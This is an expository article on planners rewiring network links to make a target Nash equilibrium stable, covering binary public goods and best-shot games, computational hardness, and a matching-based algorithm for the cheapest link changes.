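# Changing the links of a network to bring about a chosen equilibrium

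## What does it mean to change a graph to reach an equilibrium?

In a network game, the players are the nodes of a graph, and each player's payoff depends on its own action and those of its neighbours. The links may stand for friendships, adjoining houses or business partnerships. These games suit situations in which people affect some others but not everybody. For example, a vaccinated child protects the classmates she meets, and a household with a ladder can lend it next door. Most researchers who study network games take the graph as fixed and try to work out how the players will behave on it. A smaller group of economists and computer scientists start from a desired pattern of behaviour and look for the links that an outside party, the planner, should add or remove to make that pattern stable.

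"Stable" here means in a Nash equilibrium. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, a survey of the economics of social networks, define a Nash equilibrium as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is pure if every player takes one definite action instead of randomising. Because the definition considers only changes by one player at a time, an outcome can be an equilibrium even if two players would both gain by switching together. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. People who bear the burden of an action and enjoy only part of its benefit tend to do too little of it, and Jackson and colleagues treat this gap between private and social benefit as the main reason to study networks.

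Actions are strategic complements when an agent wants to do more as its neighbours do more. Reporting crime can work this way, if a single report achieves little but many together bring the crime rate down. Actions are strategic substitutes when an agent wants to do less as its neighbours do more. For example, I have less reason to buy a ladder if my neighbour has bought one. Vaccination often works this way too, because a child surrounded by vaccinated children is less likely to be infected, so her parents gain less from vaccinating her.

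### The binary public goods game

Much of the work on choosing links uses binary public goods games, in which each agent chooses whether to invest at a cost and benefits from its own investment and its neighbours'. *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification* (Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik, 2020) gives the examples of vaccination, crime reporting, spending on security, departmental committee work, shovelling the pavement and buying a tool that friends can share. *On Binary Networked Public Goods Game with Altruism* (2022) adds mask-wearing and social distancing.

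Write xᵢ = 1 if agent i invests and xᵢ = 0 if it does not, and let nᵢ be the number of its neighbours who invest. The payoff of agent i is

Uᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ + nᵢ) − cᵢxᵢ

where cᵢ is the cost of investing and gᵢ is a function that never falls as investment rises. Only the total in the neighbourhood matters, whoever provides it. Agent i therefore compares the benefit of one more investor with the price of being that investor, and invests when

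gᵢ(nᵢ + 1) − gᵢ(nᵢ) ≥ cᵢ.

When the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent. Kempe and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent invests, while *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) allows either action. The two conventions can give different equilibria, but only in games where such ties occur.

The shape of gᵢ determines whether neighbours encourage or discourage investment. The game has strategic substitutes if each further investor adds less than the one before (a concave function), and strategic complements if each adds more (a convex function). If the function is S-shaped, the first few investing neighbours make investing more attractive and later ones make it less so. Kempe and colleagues suggest the adoption of innovations as an example. The planner can summarise all of this for each agent by its investment degree set,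 which is the set of numbers of investing neighbours at which the agent would invest.

When agents differ in their benefits and costs, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Yu and colleagues construct a game of two linked players, A and B. A's benefits make it want to invest only if B does, while B wants to invest only if A does not. Whatever the pair do, one of them wants to switch. Removing the link creates an equilibrium in which A stays out, because it has no investing neighbour, and B invests.

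### The best-shot game on a star

The best-shot game is the simplest member of the family and has the clearest link to graph theory. An agent needs only one investor among itself and its neighbours, and further investors add nothing. In *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2018) give each agent a value v for having access to the good and a cost c, smaller than v, for providing it. An agent then invests exactly when none of its neighbours does. In one of their examples, each town decides whether to provide a service such as a library or fire brigade, and two towns are linked if they are close enough to share one.

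Two conditions follow for any equilibrium. No two investors share a link, because each would rather rely on the other. Every agent who does not invest has at least one neighbour who does, because otherwise it would have to provide the good itself. Graph theorists call a set of nodes with no links among them an independent set, and call it maximal if no further node can join without breaking that property. The two conditions describe exactly such a set, so the pure equilibria of the best-shot game are exactly the maximal independent sets of the graph, as *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) states. ("Maximal" does not mean "largest": a maximal set can be quite small.)

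By the definition above, this is a game of strategic substitutes. *Reverse game* (Ebrahimi and Sadeghi, 2025), which works back from an equilibrium to the graphs that produce it, classifies it as a game of strategic complements. That label does not fit the paper's own payoffs, under which an agent with an investing neighbour loses c by investing. The paper's other two examples are clearer. In the majority game, each player wants to match most of its neighbours, and in the minority game, each wants to differ from most of them.

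Suppose a star has a centre and three leaves, A, B and C. If access to the good is worth 2 and investing costs 1, there are two equilibria.

- The centre alone invests. It earns 2 − 1 = 1, and each leaf earns 2 for nothing. The total is 7.
- All three leaves invest. Each leaf earns 1 and the centre earns 2. The total is 5.

Everyone has access to the good in both, so the only difference is how many agents pay for it.

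If we link A and B, the outcome in which all three leaves invest is no longer an equilibrium, because A and B are now neighbours and each would rather stop investing and use the other's investment. The centre investing alone is still an equilibrium, since no leaf gains by investing too. The link also creates two new equilibria, one in which A and C invest and B relies on A, and another in which B and C invest and A relies on B.

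A graph can have many equilibria, with different numbers of investors. Dall'Asta and colleagues generated a random graph of 20 agents with four links each and found 128 equilibria, with four to eight investors. A second 20-agent graph, with the same average number of links but spread unevenly across agents, had 48 equilibria, with four to twelve investors.

### The planner's problem

Kempe and colleagues formulated the choice of links as a computational problem. The planner knows the graph and every agent's benefits and costs. Each pair of agents has a price for removing the link between them if there is one, or adding it if there isn't. The planner has a modification budget B and a target set of acceptable outcomes. The task is to find a new graph on which at least one acceptable outcome is a pure equilibrium, with the prices of all the changed pairs adding up to at most B.

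Pricing each change separately makes the formulation flexible. An infinite price forbids a change, a price of zero makes it free, and a price of one on every pair turns the budget into a cap on the number of changes. But these prices cannot express a bulk discount, such as a community meeting that introduces dozens of people for a single cost. Kempe and colleagues concede that adding up the prices of separate links limits how widely the model applies.

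The four targets studied are all versions of "more people should invest". The table shows each one for the best-shot game on the original star, with every change given a weight of 1.

| Target | Example on the star | Cheapest change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents invest | The centre, A, B and C | Remove all three links | 3 |
| Exactly the set S invests | A and C, nobody else | Link B to A (or to C) | 1 |
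| At least the set S invests | The centre and A, perhaps others | Remove the link between the centre and A | 1 |
| At least r agents invest | Any three agents | None, since the three leaves investing is already an equilibrium | 0 |

Getting everybody to invest can be a poor target. In the top row, the planner does it by removing every link, so each agent pays for a good it could have shared, and total payoff falls to 4. For vaccination or crime reporting, a planner may well want as many investors as possible, because the benefit reaches people outside the game. For ladders and fire brigades, the sensible aim is the equilibrium with the fewest investors, which is the one Dall'Asta and colleagues look for.

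Changing links is one of several ways a planner can influence the equilibrium. Planners usually use money. A fine for failing to invest or a subsidy for investing changes cᵢ but not the graph. A planner can also change the rules of interaction, as the designers of matching markets do where payments are infeasible, or control what information the players receive. Kempe and colleagues propose changing the network as a fourth method, by introducing people to one another, holding neighbourhood meetings, or putting obstacles in the way of particular relationships. Their example of the last is police choosing which contacts within a criminal organisation to monitor.

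Paying people to invest and changing the links demand different things of the planner. In the scheme of Dall'Asta and colleagues, the planner pays a randomly chosen non-investor to invest and waits for the others to adjust. If the new equilibrium has fewer investors, the planner keeps it. If not, the planner usually reverses the payments, and becomes more likely to do so as time passes. If this likelihood rises slowly enough, the process settles on an equilibrium with the fewest possible investors, though this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite time. The planner never needs to know the graph. Dall'Asta and colleagues remark that a planner who could rewire the network at reasonable cost would have a much easier job, since a network close to a star would do. However, that planner has to know which links exist.

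### Supporting, guaranteeing and reaching an equilibrium

The phrase "reach an equilibrium" can cover three claims. The weakest is that the target is an equilibrium on the new graph, in which case we say the graph supports it. A stronger claim is that the target is the only equilibrium on that graph. A planner usually cares about a third claim, that the agents will end up at the target if they start from what they do today. Kempe and colleagues require only that the graph support the target.

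When actions are complements, changing the graph can make an outcome an equilibrium without leading agents to it. Suppose three residents of a street do not know each other, and each would report crimes only if at least two neighbours did. If the planner introduces all three to one another, everyone reporting becomes an equilibrium. Nobody reporting is also an equilibrium, on this graph and every other, because a resident with no reporting neighbours never wants to start. So if nobody reports today, the introductions do not change anyone's behaviour. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) shows that in games of this type, when all agents begin by not acting and then repeatedly choose their best response to the current situation, they end in the smallest equilibrium, the one with the fewest agents acting.

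The best-shot game has a unique equilibrium only when the graph has no links. Starting with any agent as an investor, we can add other agents who have no investing neighbour, one at a time, until none are left. The result is an equilibrium, so every agent invests in at least one equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, every agent must invest in it, which is possible only if no two agents are linked. A planner can still guarantee some feature of the outcome. For example, linking all three leaves of the star to one another takes three additional links and leaves four equilibria, each with a single investor. The planner then knows that exactly one agent will invest, but not which one.

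The agents' starting point also matters. Suppose all three leaves of the star are investing and the planner links A and B, hoping to move the group to the cheaper outcome in which only the centre invests. If A reconsiders first, A stops investing, B and C continue, and the adjustment ends with two investors. The planner's target is an equilibrium of the new graph, but the agents have reached a different one. Predicting which equilibrium they will reach requires assumptions about how they adjust, as well as knowing which equilibria exist.

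### Easy and hard problems

On a star, a planner can find the right change by inspection. But 20 agents form 190 pairs, each of which may or may not be linked, so there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs. A planner cannot try them all, so the practical question is whether some method avoids the search.

Computer scientists consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If the steps grow with the cube of the number of agents, doubling the agents multiplies the work by eight. Checking every combination of actions scales much worse, since each additional agent doubles the work.

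For many problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time method. Lance Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Fortnow, like many in the field, believes no such algorithm exists, but the question (P versus NP) is still open.

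Equilibrium problems in network games can be computationally hard even when the graph is fixed. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a binary public goods game has any pure equilibrium is NP-complete, although they also gave polynomial-time methods for trees and complete graphs. In the best-shot game, finding some equilibrium is easy, because agents who keep improving their own payoffs reach one in polynomial time. Finding one with at least r investors is NP-hard, because it amounts to finding an independent set of at least r nodes. The fourth target in the table is therefore hard even if the planner changes nothing.

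NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method is right on every input. Particular graphs or targets may still be easy. A more demanding target can even make the task easier. When benefits are concave, convex or S-shaped, Kempe and colleagues can find in polynomial time the lowest-cost changes that make "all agents invest" an equilibrium, by recasting the task as a problem of pairing up nodes.

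## Which graphs support a given equilibrium?

Before choosing which links to change, a planner needs to know which graphs would make the target an equilibrium. In a binary public goods game, the planner can check a graph by counting each agent's investing neighbours.

### Investment degree sets

An agent i with n investing neighbours invests exactly when the marginal benefit, gᵢ(n + 1) − gᵢ(n), is at least its cost, cᵢ. The values of n that satisfy this condition form the agent's investment degree set, Dᵢ. The graph affects the agent's payoff only through n.

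The shape of the benefit function determines the shape of the set. When benefits are concave, the marginal benefit never rises with n, so an agent willing to invest alongside three investing neighbours is also willing with two, one or none. The set is therefore downward-closed, running from zero up to some limit. When benefits are convex, the marginal benefit never falls, so the set is upward-closed, running from some threshold to the maximum. When the function is S-shaped, the marginal benefit climbs to a peak and then declines, so the values of n at which it covers the cost form an unbroken run, which may begin above zero and end below the maximum. The table gives an example of each for an agent with up to three neighbours and a cost of 2.

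| Shape | Benefit from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 investors | Marginal benefit with 0, 1, 2, 3 investing neighbours | Investment degree set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0, 5, 8, 9, 9 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | {0, 1} |
| Convex | 0, 1, 2, 5, 9 | 1, 1, 3, 4 | {2, 3} |
| S-shaped | 0, 1, 4, 8, 9 | 1, 3, 4, 1 | {1, 2} |

Kempe and colleagues also prove the converse: any set of numbers, even one with gaps, is the investment degree set of some agent whose benefits never fall. One such agent has a marginal benefit of 2 at every number in the set and 0 elsewhere, with a cost of 1. A planner who knows the sets therefore doesn't need to know the payoffs.

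*Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs* (Gilboa and Nisan, 2022) writes the same information as a string of ones and zeros. The best-shot game is 1, 0, 0, …, since an agent invests exactly when no neighbour does. The paper's main example is 0, 1, 0, 0, …, where an agent invests exactly when one neighbour does. Suppose six such agents stand in a line. If anyone is to invest, the first two must, the third must stay out, and the fourth and fifth must invest. The sixth then has one investing neighbour and wants to invest too, which would make the fifth stop. So in the only equilibrium, nobody invests. If the planner links the two ends, the line becomes a ring, which supports an equilibrium with two pairs of investors, separated by one non-investor on each side.

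For this pattern, Gilboa and Nisan proved that deciding whether a graph has an equilibrium with at least one investor is NP-complete. Checking whether a given set of investors forms an equilibrium is still easy.

Klimm and Stahlberg (2023), in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs*, proved that with downward-closed sets every graph has a pure equilibrium, even if the agents' limits differ, and that a polynomial number of best responses leads to one from any starting point. When benefits are concave, a planner who changes links may end up with the wrong equilibrium, but the game will always have a pure equilibrium.

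### Which links matter

Suppose the planner wants the agents in a set S to invest and everyone else to stay out. Only links inside S affect the investors' decisions, because their other neighbours contribute nothing. The outsiders' decisions also depend only on their links to S, so links between outsiders have no effect. The planner can therefore treat the two groups separately. It first arranges the links inside S so that each member has a number of investing neighbours at which that member invests. It then gives each outsider a number of links to S at which that outsider does not invest.

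For some equilibria, no supporting graph exists. If an agent would invest whatever its neighbours did, no graph supports an equilibrium in which it doesn't invest. Parity can also rule out an equilibrium. Suppose there are three agents, and each invests only if exactly one of its neighbours does. No graph gets all three to invest, because their counts of investing neighbours would have to sum to three, but each link adds one to the counts of two agents, so the sum must be even.

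In the best-shot game, the set {0} gives the two conditions from the previous section: no two investors are linked, and everybody else has at least one investing neighbour. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two stars, each with five leaves, where only the centres invest. The equilibrium survives if a link is added between one centre and a leaf of the other star, but not if the two centres are linked.

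Ebrahimi and Sadeghi derive similar conditions for two other games. In the majority game, every player must have more neighbours who take its own action than neighbours who take the other one. In the minority game, every player must have more neighbours who take the opposite action. Links to players choosing 0 do matter in these games. In the majority game, for example, a player with three neighbours choosing 1 and two choosing 0 will choose 1, but two more links to players choosing 0 would make it switch. A fixed investment degree set cannot describe such a player, because the number of neighbours choosing 1 that the player needs depends on how many neighbours it has in total.

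### Counting the graphs

Usually many graphs support the same equilibrium. For the best-shot game, Ebrahimi and Sadeghi found an exact formula for their number. Fix which n₁ agents invest and let n₀ be the number of others. The investors have no links among themselves, which leaves one possibility for that part of the graph. The others may have any links among themselves, and since they form n₀(n₀ − 1)/2 pairs, there are 2^(n₀(n₀−1)/2) possibilities. Finally, each non-investor may link to any group of investors except the empty one, which gives it 2^(n₁) − 1 choices. Multiplying the three parts gives

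2^(n₀(n₀−1)/2) × (2^(n₁) − 1)^(n₀).

Ebrahimi and Sadeghi write the last factor as a longer alternating sum, which is equal to it by the binomial theorem. The table shows how many of the 1,024 possible graphs on five agents support an equilibrium in which one fixed set of agents invests, for each size of that set.

| Investors | Ways to link the others to each other | Ways to link the others to investors | Graphs that support the equilibrium |
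|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 27 | 216 |
| 3 | 2 | 49 | 98 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding investors makes it easier for each non-investor to be linked to one, but it also adds pairs that must stay unlinked. With either five or eight agents, an equilibrium is supported by the most graphs when it has two investors. For eight agents, that is about 24 million of the 268 million possible graphs.

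The same counts show that a graph rarely determines who invests. Adding up the supporting graphs over every possible set of investors (five sets of one, ten sets of two, and so on) gives 3,536 pairs of a graph and an equilibrium, or about 3.5 equilibria per graph.

The formulas for the majority and minority games cover only special cases, and they treat players without neighbours inconsistently. If everybody takes the same action in the majority game, Ebrahimi and Sadeghi require each player to have at least one neighbour, which leaves 768 of the 1,024 five-player graphs. If a single player dissents, they count graphs in which the dissenter has no neighbours, although no graph would support that outcome if every player had to have one.

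### Are dense graphs more likely?

Ebrahimi and Sadeghi also asked whether some supporting graphs are more likely to arise than others. They started from the possible five-player graphs, added or removed links at random until they reached a graph that supported the target, and repeated this 100 times. The targets were one investor in the best-shot game, all players choosing the same action in the majority game, and a two-three split in the minority game. In all three games, the process ended at a dense supporting graph more often than at a sparse one. They conclude that the target equilibrium is more likely to occur on denser networks.

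I doubt that the simulation can support this conclusion. In the best-shot case with one investor, the four links from the investor to the others must be present, and the other six pairs may be linked or not. Suppose that each step picks one of the ten pairs at random and adds or removes its link, and that the search stops when the four required links are in place. If we start once from each of the 1,024 graphs, every combination of links among the six free pairs is equally common at the start, and random switching keeps it that way. All 64 supporting graphs are then equally likely end points, whatever their density.

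The answer changes if a coin toss decides at each step whether to add or remove a link. From a graph with eight of its ten possible links, this rule adds a link half the time, whereas picking a random pair of nodes and changing the link between them adds one only a fifth of the time. The coin toss therefore leads the search to dense graphs more often. Ebrahimi and Sadeghi say only that they added or removed links at random, so their result may reflect the search rule more than the game.

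Knowing which graph a search ends on is also not enough to predict how agents will play on it. If nobody invests at first and agents reconsider one at a time in random order, the first to move invests and never has a reason to stop. Agents reach the target only if that first mover is the intended investor, and the probability of this is one in five on each of the 64 graphs, from the sparsest to the complete graph.

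### How wrong can the payoffs be?

So far the planner has known every agent's payoffs exactly. *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2020) defines an equilibrium's margin of robustness as the size of the smallest error in the payoffs that would stop it being an equilibrium, where size means the largest error in any single payoff. The margin is half the smallest loss that any agent would incur by switching. It is half because an error can both lower the payoff from staying and raise the payoff from switching.

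In a binary public goods game, an agent's loss from switching is the gap between its marginal benefit and its cost. A planner can therefore make the equilibrium more robust by choosing a graph that keeps this gap large. The S-shaped agent in the first table invests when one or two of its neighbours invest. With one, its marginal benefit exceeds its cost by 1, so its payoffs can be wrong by up to 0.5 and investing is still a best response. With two, the excess is 2, so they can be wrong by up to 1.

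The best-shot game offers no such choice. If access to the good is worth 1 and investing costs c, an investor who stops loses 1 − c and a non-investor who starts loses c. The margin is half the smaller of these losses, and so at most a quarter, at every equilibrium of every graph with at least one link. Giving a non-investor a second investing neighbour does not raise the margin, but it does protect the equilibrium if one of the two links turns out not to exist.

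In a coordination game, by contrast, links add robustness. Suppose a player gains 1 for each neighbour who matches its action and loses 1 for each who doesn't. When everyone agrees, a player with d neighbours would lose 2d by switching, so the margin equals the smallest number of neighbours any player has. It is 1 on a line, 2 on a ring and 4 on the complete graph of five players. A planner who wants to make agreement more robust should first add links to the least connected players.

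If players want to differ from their neighbours instead, the equilibrium with the most links between opposite actions may be fragile. Arditti and colleagues give a seven-player example in which one player is indifferent at that equilibrium, so the equilibrium's margin is 0. Another equilibrium on the same graph has one fewer link between opposite actions but a margin of 1.

### Designing a graph and inferring one

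Ebrahimi and Sadeghi present their method as a way both to find graphs that produce a chosen equilibrium and to work out which graph produced an observed one. Having many supporting graphs helps with the first task, because the planner can pick whichever is easiest to reach. But it makes the second harder, because someone who sees two particular agents out of five investing in a best-shot game still has 216 possible graphs to choose from. Seeing every equilibrium of the graph would identify it, since two agents are unlinked exactly when some equilibrium has both of them investing, but a group normally plays only one equilibrium at a time.

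A planner who needs to know the existing links before changing them may have to infer them from behaviour. Rossi, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games*, trained a neural network on examples of graphs and the actions played on them, without telling it the payoffs. They tested it on friendships between households in Indian villages, using decisions such as how many rooms and beds to have. Given one linked and one unlinked pair of households, it ranked the linked pair higher about 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the best competing method and 50% for guessing. On friendships between Yelp users, inferred from their ratings of businesses, it scored 71%, and the best competing method scored 68%. Friends may also have similar houses because they have similar incomes, without influencing each other. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their method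 cannot guarantee that only one graph fits the data. A planner could not safely use this evidence to choose individual links to cut.

Watching for longer does not necessarily help. *Revealing Strategic Interactions in Network Games Under Decaying Active Probing* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies players who repeatedly adjust their level of activity in response to a weighted sum of everyone else's. As play settles down, each round looks more like the last and adds less information. With 20 players there are 380 unknown weights, but an equilibrium provides only 20 numbers, one for each player.

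Their solution is to disturb some of the players and watch how the others respond. An electricity company, for example, could offer temporary rebates to selected households and see how other households' consumption changes. If the disturbances can affect every part of the network's behaviour, directly or through other players, and nothing else disturbs the players' decisions, the observer recovers all the weights exactly after a finite number of rounds. The disturbances can shrink over time so that play still converges to the original equilibrium, but the proof covers only very slow shrinking. With 20 players, the typical disturbance after a million rounds would still be about 72% of its initial size.

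*Strategic Origins of Network Structure* (Riedl and Smead, 2026) infers the game instead of the graph. It assumes that nobody in an observed network could gain by changing partners, and estimates the payoffs that would have produced that network. A planner who knew neither the links nor the payoffs would need both kinds of inference.

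## How can the cheapest link changes be computed?

If the planner wants everyone to invest, all of an agent's neighbours will be investing, so only its number of links matters. The task becomes a pure graph problem of finding the cheapest changes that give every agent i a number of links in its investment degree set Dᵢ. Kempe and colleagues solve this in polynomial time when each set is an interval, containing every whole number from a lowest value L to a highest value R. Concave, convex and S-shaped benefits all produce such sets.

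The method turns the task into a matching problem. A perfect matching divides a graph's nodes into pairs, each joined by an edge. If the edges have weights, Jack Edmonds's 1965 blossom algorithm can find the perfect matching with the lowest total weight in polynomial time. The main work is building a second graph whose perfect matchings correspond to acceptable sets of link changes. Below, "links" join agents in the game and "edges" join nodes in this second graph.

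### Removing links to reach exact degrees

Kempe and colleagues start from a construction that W. T. Tutte published in 1954. It applies when the planner can only remove links and each agent has a single target number of links. For example, an agent with five links and a target of three must lose two.

In the second graph, each agent has one node, called a removal slot, for each link it must lose. Each link has two nodes, one for each end. An edge joins these two nodes, and other edges join each of them to every removal slot of the agent at its end.

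In a perfect matching, every slot must pair with a link end. Suppose one of A's slots pairs with A's end of the link A–B. B's end can then no longer pair with A's end, so it must pair with one of B's slots. The link therefore uses up one slot at each agent, just as removing it would leave each agent with one fewer link. If the two ends of a link pair with each other, the link stays.

In a triangle where A and B should each keep one link and C should keep both, A and B have one slot each and C has none. A's slot cannot pair with A's end of the link A–C, because C's end would then have no partner. It must pair with A's end of A–B, and B's slot must pair with the other end. The only perfect matching therefore removes A–B, which leaves A and B with one link each and C with two.

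### Additions, intervals and prices

Adding a link to a graph is the same as removing it from the graph of missing links, so Tutte's construction also works for a planner who can only add links. Kempe and colleagues combine the removal and addition versions. Every pair of agents, linked or not, has two end nodes, and every agent has removal slots and addition slots. The end nodes of existing links can pair with removal slots, and those of missing links can pair with addition slots.

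An agent that currently has d links in a network of n agents gets min(d, n − 1 − L) removal slots and min(R, n − 1 − d) addition slots, the most it could need of each. It usually needs fewer, so extra edges join its addition slots to its removal slots, which lets unused slots pair off. Pairing off doesn't change the agent's final number of links, because each pair means one fewer link added and one fewer removed.

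The interval requires one more kind of node, called a spare. Let s be the number of links the agent would have if it used every slot, which always lies between L and R. Each unused addition slot lowers the agent's link count by one, and each unused removal slot raises it by one. The agent therefore receives s − L spares that can pair with its addition slots and R − s that can pair with its removal slots. When the spares run out, the remaining slots have to pair with link ends or with each other, so the agent can never finish below L or above R. Edges also join all the agents' spares to one another, so that unused spares can pair up. If the total number of nodes is odd, one more node joins the spares.

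Kempe and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two links in a group of ten and invests if four, five or six of its neighbours invest. The agent has six addition slots and two removal slots, so s is 6. It also has two spares for unused addition slots.

- If the agent gains three links, three addition slots and both removal slots are left over. Two addition slots pair with the two removal slots and the third pairs with a spare. The agent ends with five links, which is acceptable.
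- If the agent gains only one link, five addition slots are left over. Two pair with removal slots and two with spares, but the fifth has no partner. The agent would have had three links, which is too few, and no perfect matching allows it.

The edge that joins one end of a link to a slot carries half the cost of changing that link, and the corresponding edge at the other end carries the other half. All other edges have zero cost. In a perfect matching, the two ends of a link are either both paired with slots or paired with each other, so a changed link adds its full cost and an unchanged link adds nothing. Every perfect matching of cost B therefore describes a set of link changes that has cost B and leaves each agent inside its interval.

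Conversely, any acceptable set of changes gives a perfect matching of the same cost. To construct it, we pair the ends of each changed link with slots and the ends of each unchanged link with each other. We then pair off unused addition and removal slots and pair the rest with spares, of which there are enough because each agent's total lies in its interval. So the cheapest perfect matching gives the cheapest changes, and if no perfect matching exists, no graph supports the target.

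The second graph is not very large. It has at most 3n(n − 1) + 1 nodes, or 1,141 for 20 agents.

### A path of four agents

Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a path, with links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Each agent invests only if exactly two of its neighbours invest. Adding the link 1–4 costs 5 and every other change costs 1. For everyone to invest, each agent must have exactly two links, so the network must be one of the three possible rings of four agents.

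| New ring | Links added | Links removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3–4–1 | 1–4 | None | 5 |
| 1–2–4–3–1 | 1–3, 2–4 | 2–3 | 3 |
| 1–3–2–4–1 | 1–3, 2–4, 1–4 | 1–2, 3–4 | 9 |

The obvious repair is to join the two ends of the path, but making three cheap changes costs less. In the second graph, agents 1 and 4 each have two addition slots and one removal slot, while agents 2 and 3 have one of each. The cheapest perfect matching pairs the ends of 1–3 and 2–4 with addition slots and the ends of 2–3 with removal slots. These six edges cost one half each, for a total of 3. Agents 1 and 4 each have an addition slot and a removal slot left over, which pair with each other for nothing. (Nobody investing is still an equilibrium on the new ring.)

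A planner who made one change at a time, accepting only those that brought the agents closer to their targets, would miss this solution. At the start, agents 1 and 4 are each one link short. Adding 1–3 helps agent 1 but gives agent 3 one link too many, so the total error stays at two. Adding 2–4 has the same problem, and every removal increases the error. Adding the expensive link 1–4 is the only single change that reduces it.

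The three changes form a chain from one agent who is short of a link to the other: add 1–3, remove 3–2, add 2–4. Each agent in the middle gains one link and loses one. Golovach (2013), in *Editing to a Graph of Given Degrees*, proves that if each agent has one target and nobody starts above it, any solution with no unnecessary changes splits into chains that alternate between added and removed links. Each chain starts and ends with an added link, at agents who were short. Golovach also credits Luke Mathieson and Stefan Szeider with an earlier proof that the problem with one target number per agent is solvable in polynomial time if the planner changes only links. If the planner may also remove agents, the problem becomes NP-complete.

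Wider intervals can lower the cost of reaching the target. If the four agents would each invest when two or three of their neighbours invest, the planner could add only the links 1–3 and 2–4, at a cost of 2. Agents 2 and 3 would then have three links each, and each would use a spare node for its unused removal slot.

### Investment degree sets with gaps

Some agents have investment degree sets with gaps. An agent might, for example, invest when zero or two neighbours invest but not when one does. Graph theorists study the same question, without the game, as the general factor problem. Each node of a graph has a set of allowed degrees, and the task is to choose which edges to keep so that every node has an allowed degree. Gérard Cornuéjols found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1988 for sets that never skip more than one number in a row, such as {0, 2, 3, 5}.

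Cornuéjols's algorithm finds a solution, but not necessarily a cheap one. Dudycz and Paluch (2017), in *Optimal General Matchings*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding a solution that keeps the most edges, or the fewest. If a planner can only remove links and every removal costs the same, the solution that keeps the most links is the cheapest. Kobayashi (2022), in *Optimal General Factor Problem and Jump System Intersection*, found a simpler proof that the algorithm works and extended it to edges with different weights.

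Weighting the links lets the same approach handle additions. The planner starts from the complete graph, in which every pair of agents has a link, and chooses the new graph's links from it. Each link missing from the current graph has a weight equal to the price of adding it, and each existing link has a weight of minus the price of removing it. The cost of a new graph is then the price of removing every existing link plus the total weight of the chosen links.

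In the path example, removing all three existing links would cost 3. The ring 1–2–4–3–1 has a total weight of −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so it costs 3 + 0 = 3. The ring 1–2–3–4–1 has a total weight of −3 + 5 = 2, so it costs 3 + 2 = 5. Both costs match the table. An interval has no gaps, so this method also covers the case that Kempe and colleagues solved.

The algorithm splits each set into runs that go up in twos, so that {0, 2, 3, 5} becomes {0, 2} and {3, 5}. If every agent had to stay within one run, the problem would reduce to ordinary matching. The algorithm starts from any acceptable graph and finds the best one it can reach by moving one agent up to two runs away, or two agents one run each. It repeats this step until nothing improves. Kobayashi proves that whenever a better solution exists, one of these moves gives an improvement, so the final graph is optimal.

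*Density Matters* (2026) points out that the problem becomes NP-hard once some sets skip two numbers in a row, as {0, 3} does.

### Getting exactly a chosen set to invest

Now suppose that the planner wants the agents in a set S to invest and everyone else, the outsiders, to stay out. Kempe and colleagues solve this in two steps. First, the planner deals with the outsiders one at a time. If an outsider's number of neighbours in S is outside its interval, it already stays out and needs no change. If the number is inside, the planner either adds links to S until the outsider has R + 1 neighbours there or removes links until it has L − 1, choosing whichever set of changes is cheapest. If neither is possible, no graph supports the target. Second, the planner ignores the outsiders and uses the matching method to make everyone in S invest.

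Let us add a fifth agent to the path, with links to agents 1 and 2. Agent 5 too invests only if exactly two neighbours invest. The planner wants agents 1 to 4 to invest and agent 5 to stay out. Removing agent 5's link to agent 1 would cost 4, and removing its link to agent 2 would cost 3. Adding a link to agent 3 would cost 2, and adding one to agent 4 would cost 6.

The cheapest way to keep agent 5 from investing is to link it to agent 3, which gives it three investing neighbours, one too many for it to invest. The planner still spends 3 on the links among agents 1 to 4, so the total cost is 5.

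The two steps do not interfere because the investors' decisions depend only on links inside S, and the outsiders' decisions depend only on their links to S. For example, the new link between agents 3 and 5 doesn't change agent 3's count of investing neighbours, since agent 5 does not invest. No two outsiders share a link to S, so the planner can minimise each cost separately and add them up.

The outsiders' step works even if their investment degree sets have gaps. An outsider can have at most as many neighbours in S as S has members, so the planner can check every number of neighbours at which the outsider would not invest and calculate the cost of the link changes needed to reach it.

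### Prices, payoffs and actions

The matching method assumes that the total cost is the sum of separate costs for each link, which fails when a community meeting creates several links at once. Suppose that, in the version of the path where agents invest with two or three investing neighbours, the planner can hold a meeting, at a total cost of 1, that introduces all four agents to each other. Everyone then has three neighbours, and everyone investing is an equilibrium. The method would count the three new links separately, at 1 + 1 + 5 = 7, and its cheapest solution would be to add 1–3 and 2–4 at a cost of 2. The second graph cannot represent a single cost for a group of links.

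Kempe and colleagues suggest studying more general costs, including ones in which each additional link costs less than the one before. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Kempe and Vorobeychik, 2021) allows one action to change many links for a single cost, but those links represent who cares about whom.

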